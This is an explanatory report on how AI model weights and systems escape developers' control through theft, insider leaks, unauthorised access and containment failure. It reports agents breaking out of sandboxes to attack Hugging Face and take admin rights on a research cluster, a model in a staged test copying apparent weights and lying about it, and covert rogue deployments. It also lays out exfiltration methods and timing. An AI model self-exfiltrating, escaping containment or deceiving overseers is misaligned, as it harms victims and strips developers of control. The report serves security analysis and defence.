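# How likely is accidental or unauthorised release of AI systems from developers' control?

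## What it means for an AI system to leave its developer's control

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, normally decide who may use a system, for what purposes and on which computers. A system leaves its developer's control when people copy or use it without the developer's permission, or when it acts where the developer did not permit it to. Hackers may steal the model, or an employee or research partner may pass it on. Strangers may find a way to use it without having a copy, or the system may get into computers that its developer meant to keep it out of. The harm depends largely on what the model can do and whether anyone can still switch it off. Developers apply filters, monitoring and rules of use to their public products, but these do not constrain a person who runs a private copy.

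People who write about AI policy more often use the phrase "loss of control", which means something different. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A stolen model that fully obeys the thief has left its developer's control, but this is not a loss of control in that sense, because the thief is now the operator. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 defines the term more loosely, to cover any system that operates beyond its intended scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, class loss of control as a malfunction and treat malicious use separately. Releases can involve either, since theft is usually a means to malicious use, while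 an agent that breaks out of a test has malfunctioned.

### Weights, and where the copies are

A current AI model has two parts. The architecture is a fairly short description of a calculation, and the weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the calculation gives useful answers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, judged the weights most worth guarding because they contain the result of everything expensive in training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model from scratch requires the computing power, data and methods to train it, but someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent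 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That price assumes access to machines with enough memory to hold the model, which few individuals own but anyone with money can rent.

Weights are ordinary computer files, and a developer has many copies of them. The machines that train a model save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Each server that answers users loads all or part of the weights. Researchers keep further copies for experiments and tests, often in a cloud company's data centres, and a developer may let outside partners host the model or try it before launch. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways round an organisation's main defences. A thief can target one of these instead of the best-guarded copy. A developer can also lose track of its own copies. After OpenAI's test agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI reported that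 by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible and locked down the weights. Staff then found another little-used checkpoint from the same family, which they shut down on July 29.

Some of these internal copies are more dangerous than the public product. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and which developers use to measure what a model could do if misused. Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before making them public. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Developers can't keep a commercial model offline, because paying customers expect answers over the internet at any hour.

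A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. After a break-in it can change passwords, close accounts, rebuild servers, ask websites to take files down and sue the people responsible, but none of this erases a copy on a disk whose location it doesn't know. Encryption helps only if the files were encrypted before the theft and the thief doesn't have the key. Delaney and colleagues write that, unlike harm done on the developer's own machines, taking the weights out removes the model from the developer's control entirely, and the new holder can train the safety measures away. Much of the discussion therefore focuses on whether the weights have left the developer's machines.

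Developers have secrets besides model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents and what staff remember, and some of which a person could give away in a short conversation. Losing these secrets may help a competitor build its own system, but it does not count here as a release because it does not give anyone else the existing system.

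### Four kinds of release

*Theft* means that outsiders copy the weights without any right to access them. Security specialists use the term *exfiltration* for moving data out of a protected network without permission. RAND listed 38 methods that could contribute to theft, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker the defences should stop. The list includes distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and copies some of the other model's abilities but not its weights.

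In a *leak*, the weights get out through an insider: an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access. The insider may post the files on purpose or leave them by mistake where others can download them. Bribery overlaps with theft, but this report counts it as a leak because the defences that matter are those against insiders: background checks, limits on who can read the files, and records of who has read them.

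*Unauthorised access* means using a model without permission while its weights stay on servers run by the developer or its partner. The user might send requests through a borrowed account. The developer can end this by closing the account, but the user keeps the answers already received and, with enough of them, can attempt distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first.

In the fourth kind, *containment failure*, an agent reaches systems outside its sandbox. An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running programs or searching files, instead of only replying to a question. Developers usually have agents act inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep programs from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud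 that carry out the actions a model produces.

When an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the model usually stays where it was. The weights are on one set of servers, where the model produces text. Software passes the commands in that text to the sandbox, which runs them and sends back the results. After a breakout, the commands take effect on more machines than before. In the July 2026 break-in, one agent installed a small script on the victim's servers that checked every five seconds for new instructions. The script contained no model, so once OpenAI stopped the agents, no model was left to write those instructions.

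*Self-exfiltration* means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's network. According to Fortune (2026), a model that copied itself to another machine and multiplied would be a bigger loss of control than the July incident, in which OpenAI could still identify the model and restrict its access. The same article describes a staged test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what appeared to be its own weights to a separate server and then lied about it. Self-exfiltration starts as a containment failure but, like theft, results in a copy that nobody can recall. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI groups it with insider threats. This makes sense for security purposes, since the model is already inside the network and may have been given broad permissions.

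Agents can also escape supervision without the model's weights leaving the developer's computers. Researchers use the term *rogue deployment* for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run on the developer's own computers, and it would still be a containment failure.

### Deliberate publication

Many developers publish weights on purpose, so that anyone can download, study and alter the model. These "open-weight" models are as impossible to recall as leaked ones. RAND observes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. This report does not count publication as a release from control, because the developer chose it. The developer could test the model with publication in mind, remove dangerous abilities first, or decide against publishing. In a theft or leak, the developer makes no such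 choice, and the version that gets out may be one it never intended for the public.

The release of a model matters less if anyone can already download one of equal ability. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July 2026. A theft that is alarming when it happens may therefore matter much less two years later, though a thief who acts quickly can use the model in the meantime.

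### Three cases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited access to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model since the day it was announced. They combined the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic, with information from an earlier breach at another firm, and guessed the model's online location. This was unauthorised access, not a leak as the title says, because the reports describe people using the model but not holding its weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach had stayed within a third-party vendor's environment (SC Media, *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*). Anthropic could not fully control who used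 the model while the access lasted, and Bloomberg reported in late April that the group still had it. Closing the access would reverse most of this loss of control, but the group would keep whatever it had learned from the model's answers. It had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

The July 2026 incident was a containment failure that began as a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The only losses OpenAI lists are Hugging Face's credentials, some of its internal data and four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, according to The Record. Much of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face replaced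 credentials, and OpenAI began rebuilding its own compromised systems and quarantined the weights of the main model. But agents had placed some of the private data in public repositories, and nobody can be sure who copied it.

The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate to independent experts that the weights did not leave its servers, and that every developer should do the same after every sandbox escape. The post concedes that a hidden copy "doesn't seem all that likely", but the demand is still reasonable because agents also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19. The cluster runs sandboxes, and administrator rights over it are not the same as access to weights, though they are closer to it than anyone had intended.

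In the oldest of the three cases, in early 2023, Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, a language model, with researchers under a licence that restricted its use, and somebody soon posted the files publicly online. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was then near the frontier and considered a second case arguable, citing press reports about LLaMA and about a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Although no one broke into Meta's systems, the company permanently lost exclusive possession of its model, whereas OpenAI could still turn its model off after a far more dramatic failure. Meta's licence bound only the people who accepted it, and the company could not use it to delete other people's copies.

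### What "how likely" has to specify

If any release counts, the probability is already 100 percent, because all three of these have happened. A useful estimate therefore has to specify the route. Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought unauthorised use of Mythos was "bound to happen" because probably thousands of people at the partner companies had access. Far fewer people can read the weights of such a model, so we can infer little about one route from an estimate for the other.

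The period and the set of developers matter just as much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has a 3 percent chance per year of losing a frontier model's weights, a frontier model being one about as capable as the best of its time. If *p* is that yearly chance, *n* the number of developers and *t* the number of years, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

The chance of at least one loss is 3 percent for one developer over one year and about 78 percent for ten developers over five years. Two people can therefore agree on the facts while one calls such a loss unlikely and the other calls it likely. The formula assumes that the developers' failures are independent, and they may not be. A flaw in software that all ten use would bunch the failures together, which lowers the chance of at least one loss and raises the chance of several at once.

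RAND's experts rated the feasibility of each method of attack from 1 to 5. Each score is for a single operation by the most capable attacker in a given class against an average technology company with only basic security, and RAND adds that many attempts raise the chance that one will work. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the weights stay safe. A high score therefore does not mean that a leading developer will probably lose its model.

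A model's capability affects whether it is worth counting, since losing a model several generations old matters little. It also affects the likelihood of release, because a more capable model is better at finding flaws in its sandbox. RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods could change substantially over time. Two years later, OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws in the software around them.

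### Two positions

Those who expect developers to keep control argue that developers have both the means and the motive to do so. Weights are very expensive to produce and worth even more, so companies had commercial reasons to guard them before anyone raised national security. Terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, and most staff can do their work through interfaces that never expose the full weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with deliberately reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software of its commercial products cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Developers also learn from failures. OpenAI, for example, tightened access to weights and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. On this view, releases will happen, but they will mostly be small and the developer will be able to reverse them.

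Others think competition, unseen failures and determined attackers will defeat these defences. A company racing its rivals has reasons to deploy a model before its security is ready. RAND notes that organisations that invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches, and that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments under current systems. After taking part in the investigation, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. In that scenario the model's weights need not leave the company, and the developer may keep supplying the computers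 and training more capable models without knowing that rogue agents are using them.

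## Theft of models by outsiders

To steal a model, an outsider has to get into the developer's network, reach a machine with a usable copy of the weights, move the files out and run the model somewhere else. A defender who blocks any one of these steps prevents the theft. The common saying among security staff that an attacker needs to succeed only once applies mainly to the first step. A company with thousands of employees and many suppliers can't keep every intruder off every machine, so whether a break-in becomes a theft usually depends on the later steps.

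### Getting in

In 2024 RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, and most security specialists would recognise the majority of them. Attackers exploit flaws in software, trick people into giving up passwords, compromise suppliers, enter buildings and recruit staff. Many successful attacks are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in media software on one employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

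Developers defend themselves at this stage with prompt software updates, physical security keys for logging in, staff training, and payments to outsiders who report weaknesses. These measures stop most attackers, but they don't reliably stop someone who has a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Over nine years, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, one of the main programs for encrypting internet traffic, and attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. RAND therefore expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws available at any time. Attackers have even put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a computer security company.

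A developer can't find every flaw in its software, but it can reduce its "attack surface", which is everything an intruder could reach and try to exploit, by running less software and connecting fewer systems to each other. RAND makes this the main theme of its middle security level, and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

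### Reaching a copy of the weights

Breaking into an office laptop should not be enough to get an intruder to the weights. Developers try to keep the weights on a few closely watched servers and to log every access. Better-protected companies have staff work with a model through software that carries out their requests without letting them copy the weights. RAND thinks most work on a model can be done this way. These companies require several people to approve anything riskier.

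In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to read the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The number affects the risk of theft by outsiders as well as leaks by insiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access.

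Encryption protects files in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using special hardware to keep the data unreadable to everything on the machine except the approved program. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for full use in mid-2024. It was still a priority two years later, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights came eighth. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers, so they have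 an interest in identifying unmet needs, but RAND had already identified the same gap.

### Moving the weights out

Frontier models are large, and this gives defenders an advantage that most victims of data theft don't have. A list of customers' passwords may fit into a file that crosses the network in seconds. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes (MB). The time to send it is the size divided by the speed:

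1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Storing each number in two bytes instead of one doubles both transfer times. At the higher speed, a thief could start after staff go home and finish before midnight. The transfer would take more than a week at the lower speed, and the thief would have to avoid detection by logs, alarms and engineers throughout.

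Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model the effect of this delay by assuming that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the intrusion each day. If that chance is *q* and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *q*)^*T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 10 percent. The thief who needs 2.8 hours then succeeds about 99 percent of the time, and the one who needs 11.6 days succeeds about 29 percent. At 0.1 megabytes per second, the transfer would take 116 days and would almost certainly fail. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a defender who stops the transfer halfway has prevented most of the loss.

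A developer can therefore gain a lot of protection by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Such a cap is practical because the model's answers are small. A user who receives ten pages of text a day, about 5,000 words, needs roughly 30 kilobytes. A group of servers with a million such users would send only about 30 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.35 MB per second. If the hardware allowed no more than that, a thief would need 33 days to extract a terabyte, even using the entire connection.

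By the same arithmetic, a company with 100 million such users sends 3 terabytes of text a day, and pictures, speech and video add much more. A limit on the company's total traffic would be useless, because a whole model could leave within the normal flow. The limit has to apply separately to each group of machines that holds a copy of the model, and the developer has to make exceptions whenever it moves a model between data centres. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about this measure. Some said it was extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

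Brown and colleagues found that compression may let a thief move far less data than the original files contain, which further weakens the size argument. A limit on network traffic also does not stop a person from carrying a disk out of the building, so RAND's stricter security levels ban personal devices near the machines.

### Running a stolen copy

A thief who has a readable copy of a model and can pay for enough chips can run it, and the remaining defences help only after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that let an investigator identify which copy a stolen model came from. They found that the method was reasonably robust and needed few resources. A watermark might help a developer find the weak point in its defences or help a court establish theft, but the thief can keep using the model in the meantime.

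### RAND's attackers and security levels

How far a thief gets along this chain depends mostly on who the thief is. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should probably stop attacks of that class and all weaker ones. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
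|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
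| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 its handful of highest-priority operations. Whether a developer needs SL5 therefore depends more on how much effort China or Russia would put into stealing its model than on whether they are interested in it. That effort may increase as models become more valuable.

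RAND based the framework on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier developers and experts on insider threats. The experts scored the feasibility of attack methods from 1 to 5, considering whether the target would have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND then showed them the draft scores, invited objections, and held workshops to debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and many gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so RAND describes the published scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. It discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had already done.

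Based on these scores, the framework introduces defences against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for everyone up to and including criminal syndicates, but higher for states. A developer that prepares carefully for criminals may therefore have no defence against these eight. RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them.

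The experts mostly agreed about amateurs, criminals and ordinary hacking. They differed widely about leading states, and about spying, physical entry, supply chains and the secret stockpiling of zero-days, so the estimates are weakest for the threats that matter most. One view was that SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND gives several reasons to think that its scores are too low for states. States keep their best methods secret, and the public learns of only some of their attacks. They also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the price of developing an attack from scratch overstates the cost of one more operation.

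RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is strong evidence about what would happen if such a state made stealing a model a top priority, but it doesn't show how likely that is, because the scores are conditional on an attempt.

AI has become better at finding software flaws since the experts gave these scores. Thiergart reported that in May 2025 somebody used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were finding and using unknown flaws on their own. A small group with good agents may now be able to carry out attacks that the experts in 2024 thought only large organisations could manage. Defenders can use the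 same models to find and fix flaws first, but only in software that they control or can persuade someone else to repair.

### Which level developers have reached

No frontier developer has published an independent audit that places it on RAND's scale. The best direct estimate is the opinion of one person, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were "at a much lower security point". Thiergart has inside knowledge of these companies, but the case for the task force depends on their security being inadequate.

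Developers' own commitments in 2025 are consistent with that estimate. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard, which is aimed mainly at capable non-state attackers. The company said that two people would have to authorise access to weights and that it would limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold them. The standard did not promise to stop a sophisticated state that specifically targeted Anthropic, which puts its goal close to SL3. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Both documents describe what the companies intend to do, so an outsider can't tell from them how well the defences work.

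Evidence from 2026 is less direct. RAND's study of algorithmic know-how found that the measures at its lower levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", and that the highest levels might require help from governments. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. Neither study measured a particular developer's defences. Taken together, the evidence makes it a reasonable guess that most leading developers are at SL2 or SL3 and that some have parts of SL4 in place. No public evidence suggests that any has reached SL5. Thiergart listed whether a company could keep serving users at that level as an open question, so cost is not the only obstacle.

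On this reading, a frontier developer can probably keep out most criminals, may or may not withstand a leading state's routine operations, and would probably fail to stop that state's best effort.

### The record of thefts

The public record looks much better than that assessment suggests. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Read literally, this finding overlooks a case from October 2022. NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-making tools, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The stolen weights of its proprietary image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks, where anyone could download them, and the company could not get them back.

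The finding holds for frontier language models, the report's main concern. NovelAI had built its image models by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, and it lacked the security budget of OpenAI or Google. The case shows that stealing weights is practical and that one successful intrusion into a poorly protected store can be enough. It shows little about how hard it is to steal from the best-defended companies. The better-known leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model don't help answer that question, because they came through people who already had access.

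No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by outsiders had become public by early December 2026, though a successful spy would have good reason to keep it secret. The intrusions that did become public exposed other information. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September, researchers testing OpenAI's security found flaws that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The article mainly covers a more revealing test in October.

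### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a defunct US government cost-cutting office, founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find them. In a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral wrote that its agents found ways into sensitive internal systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for tasks such as administration and sales. The researchers reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

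Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts of customers and partners and some basic account records. The company denied that they had reached its source code, any model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It added that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software directly. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, quotes an Anthropic representative as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

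The two companies still disagree about what the test means and whether it was fair. Cathedral presents it as a warning that weak points in everyday business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the minimum. Both companies have an interest in how the test is described. Anthropic has to reassure its customers. Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and to companies, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, reportedly took part in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

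Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, Stamos thought the researchers had found significant problems. Stamos considered outside applications connected to a company's systems a difficult problem everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic said, according to the same article, that it had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws, had informed federal officials, and had switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

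The headline figure of 12 hours is how long it took to find a way into business systems, not how long it would take to reach a model. If Anthropic's account is right, it is moderately reassuring about the security of model weights. Several days of direct attack failed, the successful route led only to salary data and sales contacts, and somebody noticed. It is less reassuring that monitoring flagged only some of the activity. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, and on this evidence some of Anthropic's were not. A patient intruder could also have used the information in those systems to choose which employee to deceive or bribe next. Cathedral was working under a programme with rules and had no reason to stay hidden for months, whereas a state might.

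### Distillation

Some companies can get part of what they want from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. It is a normal research technique, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The developers of the leading US models forbid others from distilling them to build competing systems.

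In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, Moonshot drew heavily on Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

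The six companies allegedly got round US developers' restrictions through resellers, cloud providers and shared subscriptions, and switched routes when a developer blocked one. This counts as unauthorised access. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual usage, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

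Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' development and not just a supplement, but scale alone doesn't establish this. Brown and colleagues put the text used to train Qwen2, an earlier Alibaba model, at 7 trillion tokens, and billions of tokens are a small fraction of that. Still, a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason through problems or use tools, which are among the abilities the agencies list.

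A developer loses less to distillation than to theft of the weights. A thief who takes the weights gets all the model's abilities, including any that the developer's filters hide from the public. A distiller gets only the model's answers, and still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power and skill to train it. The resulting model usually performs significantly worse than the original, according to earlier research that Brown and colleagues review. Distillers also can't copy a model that the developer hasn't yet let anyone outside use. Researchers have worked out some actual weights from a model's answers, but a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, which Brown and colleagues cite, recovered only a single layer.

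The developer also keeps some control during distillation. It can close accounts, slow down heavy users or make its answers less useful for training, and it can try to improve these defences with each new model. None of this works against someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines. However, the developer can't take back answers it has already given, and abilities learned from them may spread further. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, one of the models that the agencies say it trained this way, so anything R1 learned from American models is now available to anyone who downloads it.

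## Leaks through employees, contractors and partners

Most defences against theft, such as login pages and badge readers, work by keeping out people who don't have permission. Insiders already have the access an outside attacker would need to gain, including a working account on the right network, and they have some idea of where the valuable files are. To protect against them, a developer has to limit what each account can do and detect misuse. Many insiders who cause leaks mean no harm, and some don't realise they have leaked anything.

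### How exposure grows with access

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy a model's weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them. The chance of a leak in a given year is then about 0.2 percent if 20 people can copy them, and about 18 percent if 2,000 people can. Nobody has good data on the true chance per person. But as long as the total risk is small, halving the number of people with access roughly halves it.

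More people can usually get access to an AI system than are on the official list of those with permission. An administrator who can change permissions can grant access to anyone, and an engineer who maintains the servers may be able to read what is stored on them. Cloud companies and other partners that hold copies add their own staff, whom the developer doesn't control. To assess its exposure to leaks, a developer has to count everyone who can read any copy or could give themselves access to one.

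Far more people can use a model than can copy it, since developers can give people access without giving them the files. Whether developers share models this way has greatly affected how much leaks have harmed them.

### Limits on staff and partners

The simplest way to limit leaks is to give fewer people access and to remove it when they change jobs. In a research company, this would make work harder for the many employees who study or modify the model's internals, because those without access would have to ask someone else to run their experiments.

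Two-person approval for copying the weights would make a leak much less likely if both people had to be dishonest. In the example above, the chance of at least two people being dishonest in the same year is just under 2 percent among 2,000 people and about 1 in 500,000 among 20. The real benefit is smaller, because a busy colleague may approve a request out of habit or as a favour, and an administrator who can switch off the approval software doesn't need a colleague's approval.

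Logging records who opened or moved which files. It deters people who expect someone to read the logs, and it helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop anyone from taking a copy. It also works less well against insiders than against strangers, because an engineer who opens a confidential file is usually doing their job, while a stranger's presence on a server is suspicious in itself.

Confidential computing would be the strongest limit on insiders, because even an engineer who administers the servers would see only unreadable data. It depends less on staff behaving well than the other limits do, although someone still has to manage the keys and write the trusted software that runs on the hardware.

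### LLaMA and Miqu

In the two best-known leaks of language models, the developer had sent the complete files to outsiders, which removed all of these limits. Any recipient could pass the files on without technical skill.

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It invited academics, government bodies and industrial laboratories to apply for the weights and decided case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four versions. The files totalled roughly 220 gigabytes, which would take about five hours to download on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

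The second leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous account called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it behaved like models from Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

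The leaked files were quantised, meaning each weight was stored with fewer digits to save space. At five bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the customer. Mistral made no serious attempt to recall the files, and Mensch suggested, apparently in good humour, that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

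Developers have since mostly stopped handing closed weights to outsiders on trust. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that let almost anyone download it, so there was no restricted group to leak it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let outside testers and early customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Mistral still supplies models to businesses that want to run them on their own machines, often for privacy, and those models can still leak through the customers who hold them.

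### The Google engineer

The most detailed public account of an insider at an AI company comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work required them, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Analysts and automated tools reviewed these records for signs of malicious activity. But Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he was allowed to read the sensitive documents.

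From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this got past Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors what leaves the network, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. A few weeks after the first upload, a Chinese startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded another company in China, and did not tell Google about either one.

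Google didn't catch Ding until December 2023, when he uploaded more files to another account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the more than 500 files he had taken earlier. Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Video from the office entrance showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The weakness of two-person approval is that a colleague willing to do that might also approve a request to copy a file.

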